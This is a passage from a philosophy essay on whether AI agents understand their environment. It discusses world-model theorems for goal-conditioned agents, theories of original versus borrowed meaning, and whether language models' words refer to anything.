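The 2025 theorem uses a stricter definition. The environment has finite sets of states and actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, or $P$ for short. A world model is an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each of these probabilities with a limited error. This is narrower than the usual idea of an internal structure that mirrors a domain, because it covers only the next step after each action. Someone who knew all these probabilities could still simulate any longer course of action. The definition is also weaker in that it doesn't require the agent to use the estimates.

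Richens and colleagues assume that the probabilities never change and depend only on the present state and action. They also assume the agent has at least two actions, observes the state fully, can reach any state from any other, and never chooses at random.

The agent's policy is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes a goal as one of its inputs. A simple goal is a condition that must hold now, in the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can offer several sequences as alternatives. The goal depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and alert her. To do well, the robot has to choose the alternative that is more likely to succeed, so if the repair is likely to fail, it should look for the engineer.

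The failure rate $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{agent's policy}) \geq (1-\delta) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{best policy}).$$

If the best policy achieves a goal 40% of the time and the agent achieves it 30% of the time, the agent's failure rate for that goal is $\delta = 0.25$. An agent that often fails can therefore still have a low $\delta$ if no policy could do much better.

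### How an agent's choices reveal a probability

Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pulls its handle, so $P = 0.7$. Someone who has never seen the door can work out this number from the robot's policy.

She gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can press a green button and then pull the handle ten times, returning to the door after each attempt, in which case it succeeds if the door opens *at most* $k$ times. Or it can press a red button first and do the same, in which case it succeeds if the door opens *more than* $k$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. It can always get back to the door eventually, and there is no time limit, so its chance of success then depends only on $P$. The chance that the door opens at most $k$ times is

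$$\Pr(X \leq k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{10}{r}\, 0.7^{r} \times 0.3^{10-r}.$$

The odds near the middle are as follows.

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings (green) | More than $k$ openings (red) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

The best possible agent switches from red to green between $k=6$ and $k=7$. The best choice changes at that point only if $P$ lies between about 0.64 and 0.74, so we can infer $P$ from the switch to within about 0.05. With a hundred attempts instead of ten, the range would be about 0.01 wide. The robot never has to pull the handle, because its policy determines which button it would press for each $k$. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

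The procedure works because no fixed pattern of choices is good in every world. If the door opened only 40% of the time, pressing red at $k=5$ would succeed 17% of the time and pressing green 83%. A policy that chooses well for every $k$ has to match the door the robot actually faces.

An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may press either button at $k=6$ or $k=7$, because the worse button still has more than half the better one's chance of success. At $k=5$ and $k=8$ the odds are too lopsided for that, so it must choose correctly. In general, the switch lies within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the average number of successes. This gives the error bound of the theorem:

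$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each attempt involves two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pulling the handle and one for the outcome. The button adds one more to the total, so ten attempts need a goal depth of 21 and fifty need a depth of 101. For $P = 0.7$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.065 when $\delta = 0$ and 0.092 when $\delta = 0.5$. Even for an agent with only a tenth of the best policy's chance of success ($\delta = 0.9$), the error is at most 0.065 if the agent maintains that ratio up to a depth of 1,001.

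The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opened only once in a hundred attempts, the error at depth 101 could be as large as 0.014, even for a perfect agent. That is more than the 0.01 probability itself, so the agent's policy might not reveal that the door ever opens. An agent needs a detailed model to achieve long goals or high success rates, but it can do well at shorter goals with a model that leaves out rare events.

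### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then estimated the world's probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error was 0.171 for the least trained agents with the shallowest goals, and 0.031 for the most trained agents with deep goals. Most of this improvement came from training. For the least trained agents, deeper goals reduced the error only to 0.155, because the agents' choices reflected a poor picture of the world.

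All of the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked because they did well on average. This matters because real systems usually have uneven abilities. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version of the theorem that requires an agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals.

In the experiment, each agent planned with a world model that the researchers had built into it. The procedure had no access to these models, so the results show that it can recover a world model from an agent's choices alone, but not that an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

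### Immediate goals and next-token prediction

In a second theorem in the same paper, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals must all be met in the next step needs no world model, even to perform perfectly. It only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If a perfect agent pulls a door instead of pushing it, pulling must open the door at least as often as pushing does. But the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2, or both might be 0.01. The agent's policy shows how the actions compare, which is a fact about the world, but it doesn't limit either probability. Nayebi connects this with the flaw in the good regulator theorem, since a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires coordination over several steps.

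Every agent in these theorems produces one action at a time, including the agents that pursue goals 101 steps deep. So the fact that a language model predicts one token at a time doesn't show that it has only immediate goals and needs no world model. A goal is immediate only if the success of an action doesn't depend on later steps. When developers train a reasoning model with a single score for the complete response, the value of an early token depends on everything that follows it, so this training doesn't reward immediate success.

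Basic next-token training is a harder case, because the model isn't trained to bring about any state of the world. But it demands more than the second theorem demands of an agent with immediate goals, which only has to rank its actions correctly. Developers score a language model on the probabilities it gives. In a text that reads "He pulled the handle once and the door", the model does best if its probabilities for "opened" and "stuck" match how often each word follows in such texts. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that this training can teach several kinds of prediction, depending on the context. In the sentence about the handle, the model must predict the result of an action. In "The door was stuck, so he", it must predict which action someone would take, and in "The door now stood open, so he must have", which action produced a known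 result. Next-token prediction could therefore teach a model a good deal about how the world works, although the frequencies in texts may differ from those in the world.

The first theorem doesn't show that this happens. If a language model is a policy over tokens, its environment is just the page. The outcome of every action is certain, because each token appears where the model puts it. A perfect world model of the page would contain nothing about doors. The page also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, because the text only gets longer and the model can never return to an earlier state. The theorem is more relevant when a language model uses tools to act on files, websites or machines, because those actions can have uncertain effects on something other than the text.

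### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random and rarely observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to both cases.

For random policies, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent could choose between the red and green buttons by tossing a fair coin. It would succeed half the time, whatever the values of $P$ and $k$. That is at least half of the best possible chance, so its failure rate on these goals would be at most 0.5, yet an observer would learn nothing about the door from its choices. An agent with a lower failure rate must favour the better button when the odds are lopsided enough, so an observer can estimate $P$, but less precisely than with a policy that is never random. For $P = 0.7$ and a depth of 101, the guaranteed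 error is about 0.11 for an agent with $\delta = 0$ that may choose at random, compared with 0.065 for one that never does.

The result about partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, but the goals in the proof concern the true states, which the agent can't see, and there is still no time limit. After pressing a button, a robot could wander at random until it happened to pull the handle ten times. It wouldn't need to recognise the door, and it could achieve its goal without finding out that it had. It would only need to make the right bet at the start. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. If the goals concerned the agent's observations instead, an agent to whom everything looked the same could perform perfectly without any information about $P$. Penalising the agent for taking a long time might also make the result false.

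Nayebi gives a more general reason why partial observation causes problems. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so we can't always tell from good performance which of them the agent has captured. Nayebi also proves that a successful agent in these environments needs memory. It must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions if its tasks depend on the difference. For example, a robot that can't see whether a door is locked must keep track of whether it has turned the key. This conclusion is more modest than Cifuentes's, but more informative about agents that must act on limited information.

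### Information in a policy and understanding

These theorems concern policies, and very different programs can implement the same policy. Richens and colleagues consider it a strength that their result holds however developers built or trained the agent. For the same reason, we can't use it to distinguish an agent that reasons about doors from a huge table that lists the right action for every history and goal. The table would meet the bound, just as Block's machine would pass a one-hour Turing test.

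Nobody could build a table covering every goal, because the number of goals grows too quickly with their depth. But the procedure for recovering the world model uses only a small selection of them. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With fifty attempts, $k$ can take 51 values, so a table of 102,000 first actions would contain everything the procedure needs. The argument that real systems must compress therefore applies to agents that handle the full range of goals, and recovering a model from an agent isn't enough to show that the agent compresses.

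LOOK-UP, the table of falling times and distances, can contain information that it never uses. If it lists about 4.9 metres for one second, a physicist can calculate the strength of gravity from that entry, but LOOK-UP never does the calculation or uses the result to answer a new question. Richens and colleagues say that a world model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They also say that the agent must have *learned* the model, but the mathematics doesn't prove this. A table filled in by pure luck would contain the same probabilities, so the theorem can't show that an agent meets a requirement about causal history.

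The theorem therefore does not refute premise 2, since some policies succeed without containing a world model, and others contain one in a form that few people would call understanding. It is a stronger objection to the word "only" in premise 1. If an agent meets the bound, its policy depends on how its environment works, and saying that the agent only follows a policy gives no reason to think otherwise. Such an agent would have a strong claim to understand its environment on an ability-based account, but a model-based account would still require looking inside the agent to find out whether anything there represents the environment and guides its actions.

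Even an agent that used its world model might not know why things happen. Suppose half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. Nayebi proves that, in general, even knowing these probabilities perfectly doesn't determine what would have happened to a particular patient if the doctor had acted differently. That is a serious gap if understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together.

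Nobody has yet shown that a deployed AI model meets the bound. Testing this would require knowing how well the best possible policy would do on each goal, which is feasible in a world with 20 states but not in a hospital or on the internet. Hospitals and the internet also change over time, and much of what matters in them can't be observed. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that meeting the bound at every depth is impossible for a large class of imperfect agents, those with deterministic policies that respond only to the goal and the current state. For any allowed failure rate below 1, such an agent does worse than that rate on some goal.

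Lu and colleagues suggest testing an agent's model one transition at a time. They tried this in a maze with 625 positions, again with an agent that planned from a built-in model. When they placed a key and a door where the model had passed their test, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper where the model had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The test works best in a simulator because it needs the true transition probabilities or good estimates of them. The results suggest that a capable agent's model can be accurate in the places the agent relies on and badly wrong elsewhere, so there may be no single answer to whether the agent understands its environment.

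An agent that fails to meet the bound may still have a good world model. It might know how the door works but make mistakes when it plans, so its choices would reveal less than it knows. Richens and colleagues point out that probes of its internal activity might find the model even then. An AI system's poor performance on long tasks therefore doesn't show that it has no world model.

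## What makes meaning original or borrowed

Even if an agent's policy contains an accurate model of a door, a defender of premise 3 can say that the model is about doors only for the researcher who extracts it, just as a column of figures is about rainfall only for someone who knows what the figures record. According to premise 3, all meaning in an AI system is borrowed in this way. To assess the premise, we have to know what a state needs to have original meaning, and philosophers disagree about that.

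Intentionality, or aboutness, is an odd relation because its object need not exist. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that people have had beliefs about Poseidon, but nobody has ever sat next to him, because he does not exist.

Like a road sign, a map has only borrowed meaning. A coffee stain could have the same outline as Elba without being about the island. A map is about Elba because someone drew it to help people find their way around. A sailor's belief that Elba lies east of Corsica seems different, since it is about Elba whether or not anyone interprets it. The contrast is old. According to Moisl, in *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, medieval philosophers held that written words signify spoken words, spoken words signify concepts, and concepts signify things. They thought convention linked words to concepts and perception linked concepts to things.

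The modern terms come largely from Searle and the philosopher John Haugeland. In the 2006 interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland told Costas Pagondiotis that he introduced the distinction so that philosophers could question their assumption that only minds have original intentionality. He defines intentionality as derivative if something that already has intentionality confers it, and as original otherwise. Searle prefers "intrinsic" to "original". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* describes his view that the meaning of language derives from the more biologically basic intentionality of the mind and brain.

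Calling a state's meaning "intrinsic" suggests that it depends only on what is inside the system. But if a state gets its meaning from its history with the world, that meaning would be original without being intrinsic. Showing that some machine states have original meaning, intrinsic or not, is enough to refute premise 3.

### Interpretation and error

People can't give a machine's symbols just any meaning, even if that meaning is borrowed. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) shows this with the example of a machine that prints strings of fifteen familiar symbols, such as "=5=1÷". If "=" stands for nine, "5" for "divided by", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for eight, the string reads 9 ÷ 9 = 8. On a second scheme it reads 1 + 1 = 2, and the machine's other strings also become true equations. There are $15!$, or about 1.3 trillion, ways to pair the symbols with the ten digits and five signs of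 arithmetic, and most of them produce gibberish. Someone who finds the second scheme can also predict what the machine will print. After "7401", which reads 9 − 6 =, the next symbol will be "×", which stands for three.

People can therefore discover an interpretation instead of inventing it. But a good fit between a system and its subject isn't enough for meaning. The number of rings in a tree stump matches the tree's age, so a forester can work out the age by counting them. If the tree failed to grow a ring in a drought year, the forester may get its age wrong, but the tree hasn't made a mistake. The philosopher Fred Dretske calls this kind of indication *natural meaning*, and it can't be wrong.

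Beliefs can be false, so many philosophers use the possibility of error as a test of meaning. If a state in an animal's brain means that a fly is present, the state must be able to occur when there is no fly, and it must count as wrong when it does. A map counts as wrong because of what its maker and users want from it. A theory of original meaning needs a standard of error that doesn't come from an interpreter.

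### Consciousness and the brain

Searle traces original meaning to the same unspecified causal powers of the brain that he invokes against the brain-simulator reply. Masi (2024), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, proposes, more specifically, that intrinsic meaning plausibly requires conscious experience. He accepts that bodies, cameras and human feedback may improve the connection between a system's symbols and the world, but he thinks none of this explains why a symbol should mean anything *to* the system. One of his examples is Rubin's vase, a drawing that people see either as a vase or as two faces. The ink stays the same when the viewer switches between them, so Masi concludes that the meaning comes from the viewer's mind.

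The drawing shows that pictures don't determine their own interpretation, but it doesn't show that the interpreter must be conscious. An image classifier with no experiences could also switch between "vase" and "faces" while the ink stayed the same. Masi could reply that the classifier's labels need interpreting too, but he would then have to explain why experiences don't. Some experiences, such as a vague feeling of dread, don't seem to be about anything, so being conscious isn't enough to make a state about something.

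Unconscious beliefs are another difficulty, since a sailor in dreamless sleep still believes that Elba is an island. Searle answers that an unconscious state can have intentionality if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. This preserves the link with consciousness but does not explain why the sleeping sailor's belief is about Elba rather than Corsica.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness is not enough for intrinsic meaning. He imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign deliberately, but the signs mean nothing to her. Krzanowski thinks that intrinsic meaning also requires commitment, which involves having states that are correct or incorrect for the system itself. This doesn't refute Masi, who claims only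 that consciousness is necessary. The copier also has other thoughts with their own meaning, such as thoughts about her pen. Still, the example shows that a conscious machine could produce sentences that meant nothing to it, so proof of machine consciousness would not by itself refute premise 3.

Neither Searle nor Masi gives a reason to exclude every possible machine. Searle would accept an artificial system with the right causal powers, and Masi's thesis allows for machines that have experiences. Haugeland adds that consciousness is too poorly understood for anyone to be sure that understanding requires it, or that computers will never have it.

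### Functions that nobody assigned

Other philosophers think that what counts as an error depends on what a state is *for*. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of the coin tester in an American vending machine, which they call a "two-bitser" because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state called Q and accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put it into Q. We call accepting a slug a mistake, even though the physical process is the same. The device is a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector only because its designers and owners want it to accept quarters.

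Suppose someone moves the device to Panama, which between 1966 and 1984 minted quarter-balboas that standard vending machines could not tell apart from American quarters. Quarter-balboas are now the right coins and American quarters count as slugs, so the meaning of Q has changed even though nothing inside the device has. Dennett adds that the timing of this change depends on why the device is there. If the local drinks company chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, it correctly detects the first one a customer inserts. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and Q acquires its new meaning only when someone puts the device to use.

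The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that natural selection can do for an organism what the owners do for the coin detector. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's *proper function*, and a heart is defective if it fails to pump but not if it pumps well in silence.

The same reasoning applies to a signal in a frog's brain that makes the frog snap at passing flies. Frogs have this signal because it helped their ancestors catch food. If an experimenter throws a lead pellet, the signal occurs and the frog swallows the pellet. The signal is in error because its function is to help the frog catch food, and this is true even if nobody interprets the frog. Philosophers call theories of this kind *teleosemantics* because they explain meaning in terms of purpose or function.

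A state's exact function is often unclear. The frog's signal might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". If it means "small dark moving thing", it was correct about the pellet. Dennett discusses a similar case. Fish, people and many other animals have brain mechanisms that respond to vertically symmetrical patterns. In nature, such a pattern usually comes from another animal facing the viewer, so the mechanism's signal could mean "symmetrical pattern" or "someone is looking at you". The second reading explains why the mechanism is useful, but the first better matches what it can detect.

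Dretske thinks that learning gives states more definite functions. Suppose an animal learns to approach a place whenever a certain internal state occurs, because that state has indicated food. The state then acquires a function from the animal's own experience, without anyone assigning it one. In correspondence with Dennett, Dretske said that an artefact could acquire original intentionality in this way, but could not have it when first created. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objects that on this theory a state can be in error only once learning has fixed its function. Animals learn throughout their lives, so any line between the learning period and what follows looks arbitrary.

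Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment is a more basic challenge to the idea that meaning comes from evolution or learning. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. But he has no ancestors and hasn't learned anything, so none of his states has a function. On a strict selection view, Swampman has no thoughts about a hot kettle, even though he pulls his hand away from it just as Davidson would.

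Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman would not mean anything by his words, though Davidson accepted it. Millikan responds that she is explaining what meaning is in the actual world, not analysing what people would say about imaginary cases. That is a reasonable defence against an appeal to intuition, but her view still has a drawback. It explains why Davidson avoids the kettle partly by what his thought is about, and it needs a different explanation for Swampman, who makes the same movements for the same physical reasons. The problem is less severe on Dretske's view, since Swampman could start to acquire meaningful states as soon as he learned something.

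### Whether human meaning is borrowed too

Dennett agrees with Millikan that selection is important, but he uses it to argue that human meaning is no more original than a machine's. He imagines that you want to live in the twenty-fifth century and can only get there by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a giant robot to carry it, find energy and avoid danger. Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It may compete or form alliances with other robots, and some of its projects may even go against your interests.

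If artefacts can have only borrowed meaning, the robot's plans and perceptions get whatever meaning they have from your purpose in building it. But Dennett points out that people are in a similar position. In the biologist Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, organisms are survival machines for their genes. Our capacities exist because they helped to preserve genes, even though we can adopt goals that don't serve that purpose. So if the robot's meaning is borrowed because of how the robot came about, ours must be too. Dennett concludes that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

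In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply to four claims they attribute to Dennett: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these claims for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since people can't have only derived intentionality if it is no different from original intentionality.

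Adams and Aizawa accept that human development may produce some innate representations, but they deny that these are representations *for* the genes. Genes never read anyone's thoughts about food the way drivers read and respond to a road sign. They also note that their argument doesn't depend on thoughts coming first. If thoughts got their meaning from language, language would have the original meaning.

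Haugeland counts meaning as derivative only if something that already has meaning confers it. This creates a further problem for Dennett, who says that natural selection represents nothing, but also that it deserves the credit for original intentionality if anything does. If natural selection has intentionality, then original intentionality exists. If it has none, it can't confer any on us, so human thoughts are not derivative in Haugeland's sense, even if they evolved.

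Adams and Aizawa's objection to Dennett doesn't explain what gives thoughts their meaning. Menary (2010) argues that they have no naturalistic theory of what determines content. If he is right, they have found a gap in Dennett's argument but haven't shown how thoughts could have original meaning.

Separately, Dennett argues that the meaning of a thought may be indeterminate. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. The only such gas the tribe has encountered is methane. When visitors show them acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, they call that "glug" too. They may be making a mistake, or the word may have covered both gases all along, and Dennett thinks that no hidden fact settles which. This is plausible, but "glug" definitely doesn't mean water, so the example shows only that the word's meaning is indeterminate in some respects.

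Both sides of this dispute weaken the case that premise 3 makes against machines. If Dennett is right, the premise is true but doesn't count against machines, because people understand things even though their meaning is borrowed too. If Adams and Aizawa are right, a thought can have original meaning because it isn't a representation for whatever produced it. But the robot's internal states aren't representations for its sleeping owner either. The robot uses them to find its way around, and its owner can't read them for four centuries. A sceptic who rejects Dennett's argument about human thoughts needs a reason that doesn't also apply to the robot's states.

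### Having something at stake

Haugeland suggests that computers fall short because they "don't give a damn", rather than because they lack a suitable origin. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that he thinks computers have no sense of self that experience could enlarge or diminish. Some of what people say makes sense only to someone who knows about guilt, shame or embarrassment, so a translator who doesn't see why a story is embarrassing may choose the wrong words.

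That example covers only certain subjects, and a computer could perhaps know about volcanoes without knowing about shame. In the interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland gives a more general argument. He thinks asking how anything can be about anything is ultimately the same as asking how a system can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on those things. Scientists achieve this with theories that rule out some results their experiments might produce, so theory and observation can conflict. But a conflict makes a difference only if someone cares about resolving it, and a person who didn't mind when results contradicted her theory would not be doing science.

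Haugeland distinguishes two levels of responsibility. Ordinary responsibility means trying to make theory and observation agree. If this fails even after great effort, scientists have a deeper responsibility to be prepared to give up the whole framework. He considers this deeper responsibility necessary for the kind of original intentionality that, as far as we know, only humans have. Other kinds may not require it, since a cat can presumably be wrong about where a mouse is without being willing to abandon a theory.

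In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith draws a related distinction between *reckoning*, his term for what existing computers do, and *judgment*, which requires a commitment to the world itself and not just to one's representations of it. A system with judgment would treat a mismatch between its representations and the world as a reason to change the representations.

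In the interview, Haugeland is confident that computational machines can't take responsibility. People can refuse to follow a rule, he says, but a computer can't refuse to execute its highest-priority program. This comparison mixes two levels of description. A person's neurons can't refuse to obey the laws of physics, but the person can still refuse an order. Similarly, the processor may have to execute every instruction while the system as a whole rejects a request or revises a plan. Haugeland finds it absurd to think of human conscience as a higher-priority rule. Even if he is right, he hasn't shown that a system whose parts follow rules can't have a conscience.

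His earlier position was more open. In *Semantic engines* he pointed out that a book does not act on what is written in it, whereas a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and revise them when the evidence changed, which would suggest that the opinions were really its own. He also thought that if a robot seemed affectionate, ambitious or embarrassed, it would be hard to insist that it had no feelings without some further test of what caring involves. He had more faith in the sceptical argument that computers would never even *seem* to have the full range of human common sense and values. That argument has become harder to defend since systems began to converse fluently on almost any subject.

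### What training gives a network

Parts of a trained network exist because of what they did during training, and on the selection view this resemblance to natural selection matters. But training usually adjusts a single network repeatedly, whereas natural selection works on a population of organisms that reproduce. Training is therefore closer to learning within a lifetime, which Dretske thinks can give an artefact original meaning. Fodor's objection that the end of the learning period is arbitrary also has less force here, because developers know when they stopped changing a model's weights.

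If functions can give states original meaning at all, human involvement in the selection doesn't seem enough to make that meaning borrowed. A sceptic could object that developers choose what the training rewards, so any resulting functions are assigned, like the coin detector's. But shepherds have bred dogs for their skill with sheep for generations, and whether a dog's perception of a sheep is about the sheep doesn't depend on a shepherd interpreting it that way. Similarly, developers choose the task and the score, but nobody assigns a function to each internal state that helps the network succeed.

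These functions are harder to identify. Many texts claim that Napoleon was unusually short, although he was about average height for a Frenchman of his time. Suppose a language model has an internal state that makes it continue the phrase "Napoleon was very" with "short". The state is working properly if its function is to track what people write, but it is in error if its function is to track facts about Napoleon. Training on next-token prediction rewards agreement with the text, which favours the first interpretation in this case.

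However, some states in such a model may be about more than text. The heart's function is to pump blood because that is how it contributes to reproduction. Similarly, a state's function might be to track something the texts describe, if that is how it contributes to prediction. For example, a network might predict the next move in written records of chess games by tracking where the pieces are. The state that tracks them would be in error if it placed a bishop on a square where the game had a knight. Researchers can't determine a state's function from the training score alone, because the function depends on how the state helped the network predict.

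Other training gives the world a more direct role. When developers train a model to write software, they can run its code and reward the model if the code works. If one of the model's states represents a missing file as present, the code may fail, regardless of what anyone has written about the file. This strengthens the case, on the selection view, that the state's function is to track the file. On that view, some of a model's states could therefore have original meaning while others do not. Whether the model's words refer to the same things as its states is a further question, since the words also belong to a language that people use.

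The selection view has an odd consequence for networks, as it does for Swampman. Suppose someone generates billions of weights at random and happens to match a trained model's exactly. The two networks would give the same answers to every question, but only the trained one would have states with functions. An ordinary copy of the trained model can inherit its functions, on Millikan's view, because people copy the weights for what they can do. The selection view excludes accidental networks and programs like Schank's, whose symbols have only the functions their programmers assigned, but it doesn't exclude trained networks in principle.

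Training a network with rewards doesn't necessarily give it anything at stake. The reward is only a score, and a chatbot normally receives none after training. An animal that mistakes a stone for food goes hungry, whereas nothing bad need happen to a chatbot when it gives a false answer. A company may withdraw a model that makes too many mistakes, just as an owner may replace a coin detector that accepts slugs, but in both cases the loss falls on the people who rely on the machine. Reward can teach a model to check its work and correct its errors even if those errors don't matter to the model.

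Krzanowski goes further and argues that training to maximise the likelihood of text doesn't by itself ground any commitment to truth. This is true, but natural selection doesn't reward truth for its own sake either. It favours whatever leads to more offspring, and it still produced people who care whether their beliefs are true. Krzanowski doesn't rule out that complex organisation could produce such a commitment, but he thinks current language models lack the necessary mechanisms. The training objective alone can't show this. That would take evidence about how the trained models work and what they do when observations contradict their claims.

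Dennett's survival robot has more at stake than a chatbot because it has to find its own energy. If it is wrong about where the fuel is, it may stop working for good. That risk would not satisfy Haugeland's demand for responsibility, but it might be enough for the simpler kind of original meaning that a cat has. If so, chatbots lack this kind of meaning because they don't have to keep themselves running, and engineers could build machines that do.

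## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

According to premise 3, when a language model writes "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence has only borrowed meaning. That alone wouldn't set the model apart from people, because most of the words people use have borrowed meaning too. A child who learns the name "Paris" from an atlas can talk about the city without having seen it, because other people already use the name that way. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can borrow meaning as the child does.

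This question is mainly about the words and only indirectly about the model. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) ask whether a chatbot's sentence has its ordinary English meaning, so that it can be true or false. They set aside the harder question of whether the chatbot itself means anything by it. They conclude that the sentence is meaningful, and that this conclusion doesn't require assuming that chatbots have minds or intentions.

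### The case for meaningless output

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the sentence has even borrowed meaning, so their view is more extreme than premise 3. Their argument has two premises:

- A sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whatever produced it had certain intentions and beliefs.
- Language models cannot have these intentions and beliefs.

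Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about intentions with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, "bat" meant what she intended, not what her listeners understood. The sentence about Paris is also ambiguous, since there is a Paris in Texas and another in Greek legend, and "capital" can mean money. If no intention selects one of these readings, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that nothing does.

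They extend the argument to words that don't seem ambiguous, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Even in real languages, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. To mean anything, a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions, though she needn't do so consciously. Sita *implicitly* intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

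These cases show that something has to select an interpretation, but it could be outside the speaker. When a user asks about France, the question seems to settle which Paris the answer refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for this in passing when they discuss "tall", whose meaning depends on a comparison class. They say a model's use of the word is indeterminate unless it takes its meaning from the user's prompt. But most chatbot output responds to a prompt, so this exception could cover much of what chatbots write.

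Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument for the other premise concerns how language models are built and trained. The software that splits text into tokens selects them for efficiency, not meaning, and gives "bat" the same number whether it stands for an animal or a piece of wood. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it identifies its numbers as standing for words. It is trained only to predict tokens. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway and expresses them, whereas a model only draws one likely token after another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about tokens.

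This evidence is weaker than it looks. The number for "bat" is only the network's input. Later layers combine information from the surrounding tokens, so the network represents "bat" differently in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things and help explain behaviour. To find out whether a model has such units, we have to study its later layers. The comparison with proteins doesn't help either, since neurons work much the same way whether they process speech or smells.

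### Borrowing reference from a community

A model's words might refer even if the model has no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, rely on *externalism*, the view that a word's reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt one of their examples. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, because her use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to him.

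Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can belong to such chains too. The model receives only text, but "Paris" occurs in that text largely because people were writing about the city, so the model's "Paris" can refer to it as well. The philosopher Steffen Koch defends a similar view, which *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes as covering proper names and certain other terms.

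Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name also requires an intention. Saul Kripke, who did much to develop the chain theory, said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference, because they don't intend to use it as others did. Lucy has the required intention implicitly, in that she acquired a concept of Peano from the website and uses the name to express it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model can do anything comparable. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must be very slight, and see no clear argument that models can or can't have it.

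The aardvark example suggests a test for language models. A user can tell a model that her aardvark is called Napoleon, then ask what Napoleon eats and where Napoleon was exiled. A capable model can answer "termites" to the first question and "Elba" to the second. If different internal states produce the two uses of the name, the model has something like the two concepts that Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to a person in this situation. That would come close to what they require of implicit intentions, though it wouldn't show that the model has intentions in every sense.

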